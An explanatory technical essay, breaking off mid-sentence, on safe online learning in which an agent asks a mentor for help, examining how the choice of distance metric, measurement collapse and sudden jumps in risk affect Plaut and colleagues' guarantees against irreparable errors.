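# Distance Metrics and Sudden Jumps in Risk: When Catastrophe Risk Can Be Treated as Lipschitz

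## What does the guarantee against catastrophe assume about similar situations?

Safe online learning is the study of agents that must behave well while they are still learning, in settings where some errors cannot be repaired. Most learning theory assumes that an agent can make up for any mistake later, so it may try every behaviour and keep what works. That assumption is reasonable for a program that recommends films, but not for a surgical robot, which cannot make up for severing an artery by operating well the next day. Researchers call any irreparable error a *catastrophe*, whatever the scale of the harm.

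An agent cannot learn to avoid catastrophe by trial and error alone. Suppose it has two untried actions, one leading to lasting good and the other to lasting harm. Its past observations don't distinguish them, and trying either one risks the harm. It needs outside information, such as a list of forbidden actions drawn up in advance or a person it can ask.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024; presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025) develops the second option. It proves that an agent can come arbitrarily close to its supervisor's safety record while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) generalizes the proof and adds a guarantee about reward.

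Both proofs assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. This requires a measure of how different two situations are, and risk must change gradually as that difference grows. Either can be missing. Counting the pixels that differ between two camera images can be a poor measure, because those few pixels may be the traffic light. Risk can also jump, as when ice that holds a 70-kilogram skater gives way under a 75-kilogram one.

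### The mentor model

A run is planned to last T steps. At each step the agent observes a *state* x, an encoding of its situation, and picks an action a from a finite list. The *payoff* μ(x, a) is the probability that taking action a in state x causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before.

The agent never observes a payoff. People do not observe such numbers either. A driver finds out whether the car crashed but never learns that overtaking carried a 0.2% risk. Near misses may hint at the risk, but the model does not include them.

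The agent instead has a *mentor*, a supervisor with a fixed policy π that assigns an action to every state. In a *query*, the agent asks the mentor what to do in the current state x, and the mentor shows the action they would take, π(x). The mentor doesn't estimate the risk or comment on other actions. The theory compares the agent with the mentor, so the mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, matching them offers no protection. Plaut and colleagues suggest that applications without a reliably safe mentor may be best avoided.

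The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of its T payoffs. This is true even if the steps are not independent, because each payoff is already conditional on no earlier catastrophe. Even an agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of surviving the run.

*Regret* is how much worse the agent does than the mentor over all T steps. The 2024 version of the first paper subtracts the agent's product of payoffs from the mentor's. The 2025 conference slides by Plaut and colleagues and the journal paper instead use the logarithm of the ratio of the two products. The journal paper also defines regret as the sum of the step-by-step differences in payoff. All these definitions evaluate the mentor on the states the agent met.

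### Why the total must vanish

In ordinary online learning, a good result is *sublinear* regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average per step goes to zero. Total regret is typically of order √T, which over a million steps is about 1,000, or 0.001 per step. That is acceptable for a film recommender. But if the 0.001 is extra probability of catastrophe at each step, the probability of surviving a million steps is roughly e^(−1000).

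The target is *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret must go to zero as T grows. Here T is the planned length of the run, not the time elapsed. Within a run, regret can only accumulate, because an agent compared with a perfect mentor can fall behind but never catch up. However, an agent preparing for a million steps follows a stricter rule from step one than an agent preparing for a thousand, so its total regret can be smaller.

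In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues remark that a standard technique removes the need to know T: restart the agent repeatedly, each time with a plan twice as long. This doesn't seem to work for subconstant regret, because whatever the agent loses in its first short run stays in the total. Restarts can keep the total below a constant, but they can't make it approach zero, so a designer who wants that has to choose T in advance.

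### Distance, Lipschitz functions and local generalization

A *distance* ρ(x, x') measures how dissimilar two states x and x' are. It is a *metric* if it is zero exactly when the two states are the same, equal in both directions, and never larger than the total distance through a third state. Both papers describe a state by n numbers and use ordinary straight-line distance, but note that any other metric would work.

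A function f is *Lipschitz* if there is a finite constant L such that |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L ρ(x, x') for every pair of states. The smallest such L is the largest change in f per unit of distance. If a road never slopes more steeply than one metre in ten, its height is Lipschitz with L = 0.1. A kerb across the road would make its height no longer Lipschitz, because the height would change by a fixed amount over no distance.

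One could now assume that risk is Lipschitz: for each action, the payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. The proofs use a different condition, *local generalization*:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x'))| ≤ L ρ(x, x')

In state x, the action the mentor would take in some other state x' is worse than the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between the two states.

Suppose a delivery robot's state is the slope of the ramp ahead, in degrees, and L is 0.02 per degree. The mentor drives up a 4.0° ramp but avoids a 4.5° ramp by taking a detour that is safe with probability 0.999. If the robot drives up the 4.5° ramp because of what it learned at 4.0°, its payoff is at most 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 lower than the mentor's, so it is at least 0.989.

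When the mentor takes the same action in both states, the left side is zero and the condition holds automatically, so it restricts only pairs of states where the mentor's actions differ.

Local generalization compares two actions in one state, whereas Lipschitz risk compares one action in two states. Neither implies the other. Suppose a fog bank with a sharp edge cuts the payoff of every action from 0.99 to 0.9. Risk is not Lipschitz at the edge, but local generalization holds because all actions are equally safe within any one state, so an agent loses nothing by borrowing an action from a nearby state. Now suppose that detours have payoff 1 and driving has payoff 0.7 on every ramp, and that a careless mentor takes detours up to 5° and drives beyond that. Risk is Lipschitz because each action's payoff is constant, but local generalization fails. An agent at 4.99° that borrows the mentor's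 action from 5.01° loses 0.3, and the loss is the same however close together the two ramps are.

The careless mentor is what went wrong in the second case. Plaut and colleagues prove that if risk is Lipschitz with constant L *and* the mentor always picks the safest action, then local generalization holds with constant 2L. The proof goes from x to x' and back:

1. μ(x, π(x')) ≥ μ(x', π(x')) − L ρ(x, x'), because risk is Lipschitz for the action π(x').
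2. μ(x', π(x')) ≥ μ(x', π(x)), because the mentor's action is the best one in x'.
3. μ(x', π(x)) ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − L ρ(x, x'), because risk is Lipschitz for the action π(x).

Combining these gives μ(x, π(x')) ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − 2L ρ(x, x'). The mentor's own action π(x) is optimal in x, so the borrowed action π(x') can do no better there. The gap μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x')) therefore lies between 0 and 2L ρ(x, x').

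The factor of 2 is necessary because if one action gets safer at rate L while the other gets more dangerous at rate L, the gap between them grows by 2L per unit of distance from the crossing point. The result also requires an exactly optimal mentor. If the mentor is always within δ of the best payoff, the same three steps give a bound of 2L ρ(x, x') + δ, and the δ does not shrink as the states approach each other.

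(One sentence in the main text of the 2024 version has the implication running from local generalization to Lipschitz risk. The proposition itself runs the other way, as does the journal paper, and the fog bank shows that the reverse is false.)

In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues defend the condition by appealing to people's ordinary ability to apply lessons from one case to a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risk, other things being equal. They argue that if the risk did jump for every spot above 3 mm, a better encoding of the image would place the two spots far apart. The condition then depends on the encoding, and it is an open question whether encodings can satisfy it. They also prove that without the condition, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for quite simple mentors.

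### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The journal paper's algorithm wraps a safety check around an ordinary learner, the *default learner*, whose only job is to predict what the mentor would do. The agent keeps a list of states it has asked about as unfamiliar, each with the mentor's action there. It also has a *familiarity threshold* ε, a distance that it fixes at the start. At each step:

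1. The agent observes the state x, and the default learner proposes an action a.
2. The agent goes through its list, looks only at states where the mentor took that same action a, and finds the nearest one.
3. If the nearest is farther away than ε, or if there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and the action to the list.
4. Otherwise the agent takes action a.

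The restriction in the second step is essential because a nearby state where the mentor did something else does not support the proposal. A state can therefore count as familiar for one proposed action and unfamiliar for another. Suppose the robot's list holds a 2.0° and a 4.0° ramp where the mentor drove, and a 6.0° ramp where the mentor took a detour, with ε at 0.5°. The robot then reaches a 4.3° ramp. If the default learner proposes driving, the nearest supporting case is 0.3° away, so the robot drives. If it proposes a detour, the nearest supporting case is 1.7° away, so the robot asks for help.

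To train the default learner, the agent also queries the mentor at random moments, about k times in the whole run. One suitable learner keeps a weight for every policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weight of each policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer. When a random query falls on a familiar state, the algorithm as written still takes the proposed action, even if the mentor has just shown a different one. This keeps the default learner's behaviour simple enough to analyse, but a practical version would presumably follow the mentor.

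The agent does not need to know L, and ε depends only on T and n. A larger L weakens the guarantee without changing the agent's behavior. If no finite L existed, the agent would still behave the same way, and because it never observes payoffs, it would have no sign that the guarantee did not hold.

### Mistakes times cost per mistake

Call it a mistake when the default learner proposes something other than the mentor's action. Where the proposal is right, the agent ends up doing what the mentor would do, whether it asks or not, and loses nothing. That leaves the mistakes. If the agent asked, it took the mentor's action and again lost nothing. If it did not ask, then its list contains a state x' within ε of x where the mentor took the proposed action, so a = π(x'). Local generalization now applies directly:

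μ(x, a) = μ(x, π(x')) ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − Lε

No single mistake costs more than Lε. Regret, in its summed form, is therefore at most the expected number of mistakes times Lε.

A bound on the sum of the payoff gaps between mentor and agent also bounds the gap between their overall chances of survival. For two steps, with mentor payoffs a₁, a₂ and smaller agent payoffs b₁, b₂, the difference of the products a₁a₂ − b₁b₂ equals a₂(a₁ − b₁) + b₁(a₂ − b₂). This is at most (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) because all the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the same holds for any number of steps. The logarithmic version in the journal paper needs an extra factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the smallest possible payoff, and it fails if some action is certain to cause a catastrophe.

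A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but makes more states unfamiliar. A larger k gives the default learner more feedback, so it makes fewer mistakes, but requires more queries. Some of the queries caused by unfamiliarity occur where the default learner was wrong, and the mistake count already covers these. Any two of the others with the same mentor action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the second would have counted as familiar. For each action, only about (D/ε)^n points that far apart fit into a bounded region, where D is the greatest distance between two states that occur. The number of dimensions n therefore enters the guarantee as an exponent.

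With the choices that Plaut and colleagues make in the journal paper, the orders of growth are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | In n dimensions | For n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity threshold ε | T^(−1/(n+1)) | T^(−1/2) |
| Expected mistakes | T^(1/(2n+2)) | T^(1/4) |
| Total regret | L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) | L · T^(−1/4) |
| Queries | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(3/4) |

The number of mistakes grows with T, but the guarantee still holds because the harm from each mistake falls faster. The 2024 version of the first paper has less regret but more queries, with regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In both cases, the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero, though very slowly in high dimensions.

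### What else the theorem needs

The agent must know the *policy class*, a set of policies that includes the mentor's, such as all rules of the form "brake above speed v". The class must also be learnable in one of two senses. In the first, the class has finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of states on which it can produce every pattern of two actions, and the states are *σ-smooth*, meaning that no set of states ever gets more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed baseline distribution. In the second, the class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an opponent choosing states one by one can force on the best possible predictor. The second option allows any sequence of states but excludes many simple classes. Even the class of braking rules has infinite Littlestone dimension if speed is continuous.

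Local generalization cannot replace these conditions. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections, where knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the correct action in the next. A wrong guess causes only a small loss, because L limits the loss within a narrow section. But if the agent queries the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, the number of sections can be chosen so that the agent never queries in most of them, yet the small losses still compound into near-certain catastrophe over T steps. This happens even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

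The journal paper mainly adds a result about reward. In the model so far, the mentor's policy is judged on the states the agent reached, so an agent that has got into a hopeless position can look fine from then on. Plaut and colleagues therefore also compare the two in a Markov decision process, where each action affects the next state, and let agent and mentor follow their own paths from the same start. Local generalization then has to hold for the transitions, so using the mentor's action from x' in state x may change the probability of any set of next states by at most L ρ(x, x'). Under that condition, regret on reward is at most of order T times the catastrophe regret. Its average per step goes to zero, though its total does not. The proof treats "the next state lies in this set" as a payoff. This is valid because an agent that never observes payoffs behaves the same whatever they are,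 so one run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumption.

Last, the agent needs the exact distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state on the list. This distance must be measured in the encoding where local generalization holds, though the agent does not need to build that encoding. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they consider it an unsolved problem.

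## How does the guarantee change with the distance that is used?

The constant L is a change in payoff per unit of distance, so its value depends on the distance used. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) writes a Lipschitz constant with two subscripts, one for the distance between inputs and one for the distance between outputs, since changing either distance can change the constant.

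Theorists mostly take these distances as given. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019) assumes that a proper distance between states is available, whether the state is a raw-pixel image or a list of positions and velocities. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that a policy's long-run value is Lipschitz, also starting from given distances on states and on actions.

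The choice of output distance matters a lot for the reward result, where the output is a probability distribution over next states. For catastrophe the output is a payoff, so the distance is just the difference between two numbers. Asadi and colleagues compare a world that randomly adds or subtracts an amount c₁ from the state with a model that adds or subtracts c₂. *Total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes, is at its maximum whenever the outcomes of the two do not overlap, however close c₁ is to c₂. The *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is |c₁ − c₂|.

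Plaut and colleagues use total variation for their reward result. Suppose a mentor drives a delivery robot up ramps below 4.2° and takes a detour around steeper ones. The two actions leave the robot in different places, on the ramp or on a side street, so the total variation between their outcomes is 1. Local generalization then requires ramps just below 4.2° to be at least 1/L away from ramps just above it. Measured in degrees, these ramps can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L satisfies this condition. The catastrophe result has a weaker condition, which requires only that the two actions be equally safe at the slope where the mentor switches.

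### Units and dimension

Suppose a robot's state is its distance from the nearest person, from 0 to 1 metre, and L is 1 per metre. In millimetres, L is 0.001 per millimetre and the diameter D of the state space is 1,000, so the product LD is still 1. LD is the most that the agent can lose in one step by using the mentor's action from the farthest state. If LD is 1 or more, the Lipschitz assumption does not limit the loss for the farthest pairs of states, because a payoff cannot fall by more than 1.

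The published algorithm does depend on units, though. It sets the familiarity threshold to ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), a number without units, which is 0.0001 for a run of 100 million steps in one dimension. If distance is measured in metres, the threshold is a tenth of a millimetre. If it is measured in millimetres, the threshold is a thousand times smaller. For the same robot and person, switching from metres to millimetres therefore makes the bound on regret a thousand times smaller, but the robot may have to ask about a thousand times as many unfamiliar states. Setting ε as a fraction of D removes the problem, but D must then be estimated before the run.

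Units cause more trouble when the state has several coordinates, because straight-line distance mixes them. Say the state consists of a ramp's slope and the robot's speed, and two situations differ by 3° and 0.5 metres per second. With slope in degrees, the distance is about 3.04, nearly all of it due to slope. With slope in radians, 3° becomes 0.05 and the distance is about 0.50, nearly all of it due to speed. No single factor converts one distance into the other, so they can rank pairs of situations differently by closeness. The most efficient choice scales each coordinate in proportion to how fast risk changes along it, but this requires already knowing a good deal about the risk.

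Adding a coordinate that does not affect risk, such as the colour of a wall, weakens the guarantee by raising the dimension n, even though it does not raise L.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

Plaut and colleagues give their bounds as orders of growth, which leave out constant factors, so the following estimate is rough. Suppose T = 100 million steps, and the hidden constants, L, D, the VC dimension and σ are all 1. (σ = 1 is the most favorable case, in which every state comes from the baseline distribution itself.) The agent queries the mentor k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times at random, and its default learner makes about (T/k)(ln k + 1) mistakes, each adding at most Lε to the risk. In one dimension (n = 1), k is a million, so the learner makes about 100 × 14.8 ≈ 1,480 mistakes. At 0.0001 each, they add up to about 0.15.

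| Dimensions n | Threshold ε | Random queries, share of steps | Queries about unfamiliar states, share of steps, per action | Mistakes | Total bound | Total bound with ε retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.01% | 1,480 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 350 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10% | 1% | 170 | 1.7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 43% | 19% | 43 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

The total bound limits the gap between the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run and the agent's. If the mentor is certain to survive, a total bound of 0.15 means the agent survives with probability at least 0.85. A bound above 1 is uninformative, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. With the published settings, the bound already exceeds 1 in three dimensions.

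In ten dimensions, a longer run doesn't help at any realistic scale. The bound rises until T is about a billion, drops below 1 at around 10^44 steps, and reaches 0.15 at around 10^66.

The last column shows the effect of tuning ε differently. In one dimension, with the published threshold, the agent makes only about 10,000 queries per action about unfamiliar states, compared with a million random queries. Lowering ε until the two numbers match reduces the bound to 0.0015 but adds about a million queries per action. In ten dimensions the same adjustment barely helps, because halving ε can multiply the number of states the agent must ask about by 2^10 = 1,024.

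This calculation leaves out constants that weaken the guarantee. Including the default learner's constants in the journal paper's proof raises the one-dimensional bound from 0.15 to about 0.29. The argument that limits queries about unfamiliar states has a hidden factor that grows roughly as 2.1^n. For n = 10 and D = 1, this factor is about 1,100, which makes the limit on queries larger than the number of steps. The one-dimensional bound also rises to about 1.1 when σ = 0.01, which means that a situation can come up a hundred times as often as under the baseline.

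However, the bound is proportional to LD, which need not be 1. If taking an action that is safe in the farthest state adds at most 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe in a step, the ten-dimensional bound falls to 0.08, which is informative. If risk climbs from 0 to 1 across a hundredth of the state space, LD is 100 and the one-dimensional bound is about 15. These are all upper bounds, so a bound of 8 means that the theorem offers no assurance about an agent, not that the agent is dangerous.

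Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in T when the dimension n is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples before the run starts, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own queries. They also note that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), in settings where the agent can recover from any error. So the weaker guarantee in high dimensions seems to come from learning by similarity in general, not from catastrophe in particular.

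The proof uses n to count how many states can lie more than ε apart. If the states lie on a low-dimensional surface in a space with many coordinates, as *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* suggests for video-game images and robot measurements, the count depends on the dimension of the surface. A designer who knew that dimension may be able to use it in place of n, but straight-line distance would still have to be the right way to measure distance along the surface.

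### Any risk is Lipschitz under some distance

So far the distance has been fixed, and the risk has had to be Lipschitz under it. Instead, a designer can always choose a distance that makes the risk Lipschitz. Three such distances show the drawbacks of doing this.

The crudest distance is the *discrete distance*, which puts any two different states at distance 1. Payoffs never differ by more than 1, so every risk function is Lipschitz with L = 1, and local generalization holds for every mentor, even a careless one. But any ε below 1 makes every new state unfamiliar. In a continuous world the agent practically never meets the same state twice, so it asks at every step, which makes it exactly as safe as the mentor but never independent. In the theorem, this constant asking corresponds to a high dimension, because it takes T − 1 coordinates to place T points at distance 1 from one another.

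The discrete distance is sensible if the world has only a few states that keep coming back. Plaut and colleagues discuss two earlier guarantees, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and by Kosoy (2019), that hold without a measure of similarity because they assume a finite number of states. Both regret bounds grow in proportion to that number.

A more refined option is to define distance by the risk itself:

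ρ(x, x') = the largest value, over all actions a, of |μ(x, a) − μ(x', a)|

Risk is then Lipschitz with L = 1 by definition. Two different states can be at distance zero, so this is a *pseudo-metric*, but that causes no problem here. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) defines a similar distance for rewards, the largest difference between two states' expected future rewards over all actions, and proves in a lemma that this reward function is Lipschitz with constant 1 under that distance.

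The agent must know μ to compute this distance, but it never observes payoffs. If it did know μ, it could take the safest action and ignore the mentor. The distance also doesn't solve the problem of the careless mentor, who avoids gentle ramps and drives up steep ones. Driving is equally risky on every ramp, so all ramps are at distance zero from each other, but an agent can still lose 0.3 by copying the mentor's action from another ramp.

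The third option keeps the ordinary distance and adds a penalty for crossing a threshold. Suppose risk changes by at most L per unit everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps by J. The new distance is |x − x'|, plus J/L if the two states lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The change in risk between two states on opposite sides is at most L|x − x'| + J, which is L times the new distance. The agent needs only a few extra queries around the threshold, because the space it has to cover is the same as before.

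Adding a penalty to the distance for crossing the threshold requires the designer to know where the threshold is. Say the risk of leaving a spot on an X-ray untreated rises by 0.01 per millimetre of its size and jumps by 0.2 just above 3 mm. The penalty is 0.2/0.01 = 20 mm, so a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm are now 20.1 mm apart. If the designer puts the threshold at 3.5 mm by mistake, the same two spots are 0.1 mm apart, and the agent will borrow an action from one for the other. With several coordinates, the threshold becomes a surface, and the designer has to know all of it.

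The discrete distance makes the agent ask about everything, and the other two build in facts that the agent was supposed to learn. So the claim that *some* distance satisfies local generalization is true in every possible world. It is informative only if the agent can compute that distance, and if n and LD are small under it.

### The 3 mm spot and the better encoding

In the X-ray case, cancer risk jumps for spots over 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart.

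They concede that building such an encoding may be hard, but the agent only has to find the distance to the nearest relevant state on its list, which they consider more tractable. Plaut and colleagues go further in the earlier paper, writing that a suitable embedding only has to exist and the agent needn't know which one.

The algorithm needs less information than a distance or an encoding. At each step it only needs to know whether the list contains a state within ε of the current one, paired with the proposed action. Exact distances would provide as much information as an encoding, because a detector that gave them for any list would give them for lists with one entry, and so for every pair of points. Those distances determine the points up to shifting, rotating and reflecting the whole set.

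However, the yes or no must be correct for the encoding in which the assumption holds. Suppose the agent has asked about spots of 2, 2.5 and 3 mm, and the mentor has said to wait each time. Now it sees a spot of 3.1 mm, and the default learner proposes waiting. The safe answer is that this spot is unfamiliar. But it is only 0.1 mm larger than a known case, and a detector of unusual images would presumably not flag it. To answer correctly, the detector has to reflect the threshold at 3 mm. It can't learn this from the mentor's three answers, which are equally consistent with a threshold at 3 mm, at 5 mm, or no threshold.

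If doctors already know about the threshold, the designer can write it into the encoding, and the reply works. If nobody knows about it, the better encoding exists mathematically, as the discrete distance does, but the agent has no way to use it.

The extreme case of a better encoding puts two states at distance 0 if the mentor would act the same way in both, and at distance 1 otherwise. Local generalization then holds with L = 1 for any risk and any mentor, and the agent would need one query per action for the whole run, plus any random ones. But computing this distance requires knowing which states call for the same action, which is most of what the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor. In general, an encoding gets better, in the sense that the reply needs, by containing more of this information.

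### Stretching and collapse

In practice the agent will compute some distance that is neither perfect nor useless. Plaut and colleagues name a more realistic model of unfamiliarity detection as future work. A simple version is easy to derive. Let ρ be a distance for which local generalization holds with constant L, and let r be the distance that the agent computes. Suppose that for every pair of states

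ρ(x, x') ≤ κ r(x, x') + δ

The number κ measures *stretching*, since the true distance can be κ times as large as the computed one. Two states that look identical to the agent can also be as much as δ apart, and δ measures this *collapse*.

When the agent acts without asking, its list contains a state x' with r(x, x') ≤ ε where the mentor took the proposed action. The true distance to x' is then at most κε + δ, so by local generalization a mistake costs at most L(κε + δ). The number of mistakes stays the same, because the default learner works from the policy class and makes no use of distance. The bound on regret therefore becomes

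expected mistakes × L(κε + δ)

Stretching is fairly harmless. If risk has Lipschitz constant L in the true encoding, and the true encoding has constant κ relative to the computed one, then risk has a constant of at most κL in the computed one. This follows from a lemma by Asadi and colleagues, which shows that Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. The theorem therefore still applies, with κL in place of L. With κ = 3, the one-dimensional figure rises from 0.15 to 0.44.

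Collapse is much worse, because δ does not shrink when ε does. In the one-dimensional example, δ = 0.01 adds 1,480 × 0.01 = 14.8, so the bound goes from 0.15 to about 15. Retuning ε, which had cut 0.15 to 0.0015, does not change the 14.8. Asking at random more often helps somewhat, but even if the agent did so on a tenth of all steps, about 170 mistakes would remain and the bound would be about 1.7. A longer run makes the bound worse, because the number of mistakes grows with T and each may now add a fixed amount to it. At T = 10^12 the bound is 0.02 without collapse and over 200 with it. At T = 10^8, collapse adds no more than 0.15 only if δ is at most 0.0001, the value of ε.

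(A mentor who sometimes falls short of the safest action by 0.01 has much the same effect.)

Even a decent sensor can give δ = 0.01. Suppose the delivery robot measures slopes between 0° and 10°, each reading may be off by up to 0.05°, and risk depends on the actual slope. Two ramps that give the same reading can differ by up to 0.1°, which is 0.01 of the range. The algorithm's threshold of 0.0001 of the range would be 0.001°.

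As with the constants, this is a worst case. It assumes that the default learner makes mistakes on exactly the pairs of states that the computed distance confuses. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the real loss could be far smaller. But there is reason to expect them to coincide, because a learner that relies on the same measurements has trouble with the same pairs.

The opposite inequality, r(x, x') ≤ κ' ρ(x, x') + δ', limits the number of queries and has no effect on safety. Suppose the agent asked about two states because they were unfamiliar, although the default learner had the right action for both. If the mentor action is the same in both, the states are more than ε apart in the computed distance, and therefore more than (ε − δ')/κ' apart in the true one. Only about (κ'D/(ε − δ'))^n states that far apart fit into the space. Stretching in this direction therefore multiplies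 this limit by κ'^n, which for κ' = 2 is 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten. If δ' is as large as ε, the limit disappears. With the slope sensor above, two readings of the same ramp can differ by a hundred times ε, so the agent may keep asking about a ramp it has already asked about.

Multiplying all the computed distances by ten can make the agent ask more often, but it does not remove collapse, because two states whose computed distance is zero stay at zero. Adding a constant makes that distance positive, but once the constant exceeds ε, every state is unfamiliar and the agent asks at every step, as it does under the discrete distance. To remove collapse, the designer has to give the agent a measurement that tells the two states apart.

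## When does a sudden jump in risk break the guarantee?

A better sensor can remove collapse, because collapse comes from the measurement. A jump is in the risk itself, so even an agent that measures every distance perfectly will run into it. Some jumps are harmless and others make a catastrophe almost certain, depending mostly on where the jump lies relative to the mentor's decisions.

### A hidden interval

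In the appendix to their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that a sudden jump in risk can break the guarantee. In their example, each state is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The mentor takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 everywhere else. Matching the mentor has payoff 1 and not matching has payoff 0, so a single mismatch causes a catastrophe. If an agent queries the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1 as the number of steps T grows, which means that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, while the mentor never does.

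Apart from the jump, this is an easy problem. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two states but cannot contain the outer two of three states without the middle one. The states come directly from the baseline distribution, which is the most favourable case of σ-smoothness. An ordinary learner would make few mistakes here, but the agent must not make any.

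The proof leaves the interval implicit. Suppose T is 100 million and the agent makes a million queries, roughly as many as the published algorithm makes in one dimension.

1. Cut the range into m = 10 million equal sections and choose one at random as the mentor's interval.
2. The agent can only ask about the state it is in, so each query checks one section. A million queries find the special section with probability at most 0.1.
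3. About T/m = 10 states fall in the special section during the run. The probability that none does is about e^(−10), which is less than 0.0001.
4. In a section it has not asked about, the agent has to guess. If it always takes action 0, it is wrong in the special section. If it ever takes action 1, it is right only if it happens to be in the special section, and the chance of that is about one in nine million.

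The agent therefore survives with probability of at most about 0.1. For q queries, Plaut and colleagues choose m close to √(qT), which limits survival to about √(q/T) plus a term that shrinks faster. An agent that asks on one step in 10,000 survives with probability of about 1%. This is an average over all the places where the interval could be, so in at least one of them the agent does no better. It doesn't help the agent to know exactly how the trap works. (Three signs in the printed proof are wrong, two inequalities in its second part and an exponent in its third, but the result stands.)

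In Plaut and colleagues' other impossibility result, the one with many small sections and small losses, the risk changes gradually but the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Here the policy is simple but the risk jumps. Together, the two results show that neither gradually changing risk nor a simple policy is enough on its own.

The argument still works if a mismatch isn't certain to be fatal. Suppose each mismatch adds 0.2 to the risk instead of 1. The agent does best by taking action 0 wherever it has not asked, and if it has missed the special section, it makes about 10 mismatches there. Its overall probability of survival is about 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.22. As T grows, more states fall in the special section, so a jump of any fixed size eventually brings the probability of survival close to zero.

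However, a sudden jump doesn't break the guarantee for some simple policy classes. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor switches only once, from action 0 below some point to action 1 above it. The agent can avoid every mistake, however large the jump, by asking whenever the state lies between the highest state where the mentor took action 0 and the lowest state where they took action 1. This gap shrinks quickly when the states are random, so about 38 queries are enough for 100 million steps. The same rule doesn't work if the mentor takes a different action only within some interval. Until the agent has found the interval, it could lie between any two known states, so the agent has to ask at nearly every step. Knowing a minimum width for the interval would be enough, because the agent could stop searching once its known states were closer together than that. With intervals, then, the jump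 breaks the guarantee for every possible agent because the dangerous region can be arbitrarily small.

### Why a smaller familiarity threshold does not help

The published algorithm instead queries the mentor at random moments and when a state is unfamiliar. A jump can undermine it even if the mentor switches only once.

The guarantee bounds regret by the number of mistakes times Lε, the most that one mistake can cost. If the risk jumps by J between the current state and the state whose action the agent borrows, that cost can be as high as Lε + J, and the bound on regret becomes

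expected mistakes × (Lε + J)

This has the same form as the bound with collapse, with J in place of Lδ. A smaller ε reduces only the first part. In the worked example, which has 1,480 mistakes, a jump of 0.2 gives a bound of about 296.

A learner makes its mistakes where the mentor is hardest to predict, which is near the point where the mentor switches. A mentor who knows about a jump has a reason to switch there, so the learner's mistakes may happen near the jump. The bound would be far too pessimistic if most of them happened elsewhere.

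Suppose a delivery robot's mentor drives up ramps below a certain slope and takes a detour around steeper ones, and the risk of driving jumps by 0.2 at that slope. All slopes in the range are equally likely, and the robot queries the mentor at a million random moments in a run of 100 million steps. In the second half of the run, it knows the mentor's action at 500,000 or more slopes, so it knows the switching point to within a few millionths of the range. If it guesses that the mentor switches in the middle of the remaining gap, it is wrong about 35 times in that half, and in about 17 of those cases it drives where the mentor would have taken a detour.

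The familiarity check almost never catches these mistakes, because the list nearly always contains a ramp where the mentor drove that is within 0.0001 of the current one. Seventeen steps with an extra risk of 0.2 each leave the robot with about a 3% chance of surviving the second half. If the risk of driving instead rose gradually from the switching point with L = 1, each of these mistakes would add about a millionth to the risk.

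Lowering ε leaves fewer ramps near the jump where the robot might not ask, but it takes more queries. About εT ramps fall in the band within ε above the switching point during the run, and covering the range with known ramps no more than ε apart takes about 1/ε queries. The product of these two numbers is T, so reducing one increases the other. If the robot asks about a million unfamiliar ramps, which is 1% of its steps, about 100 ramps still fall in that band. To bring that number below one, the robot would have to ask at every step.

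### The jump and the mentor's switching point

Local generalization puts no restriction on two states where the mentor acts the same way, so a jump between two such states cannot violate it. One can make this more precise. For a state x and an action a, let d(x, a) be the distance from x to the region where the mentor takes action a. Local generalization is equivalent to

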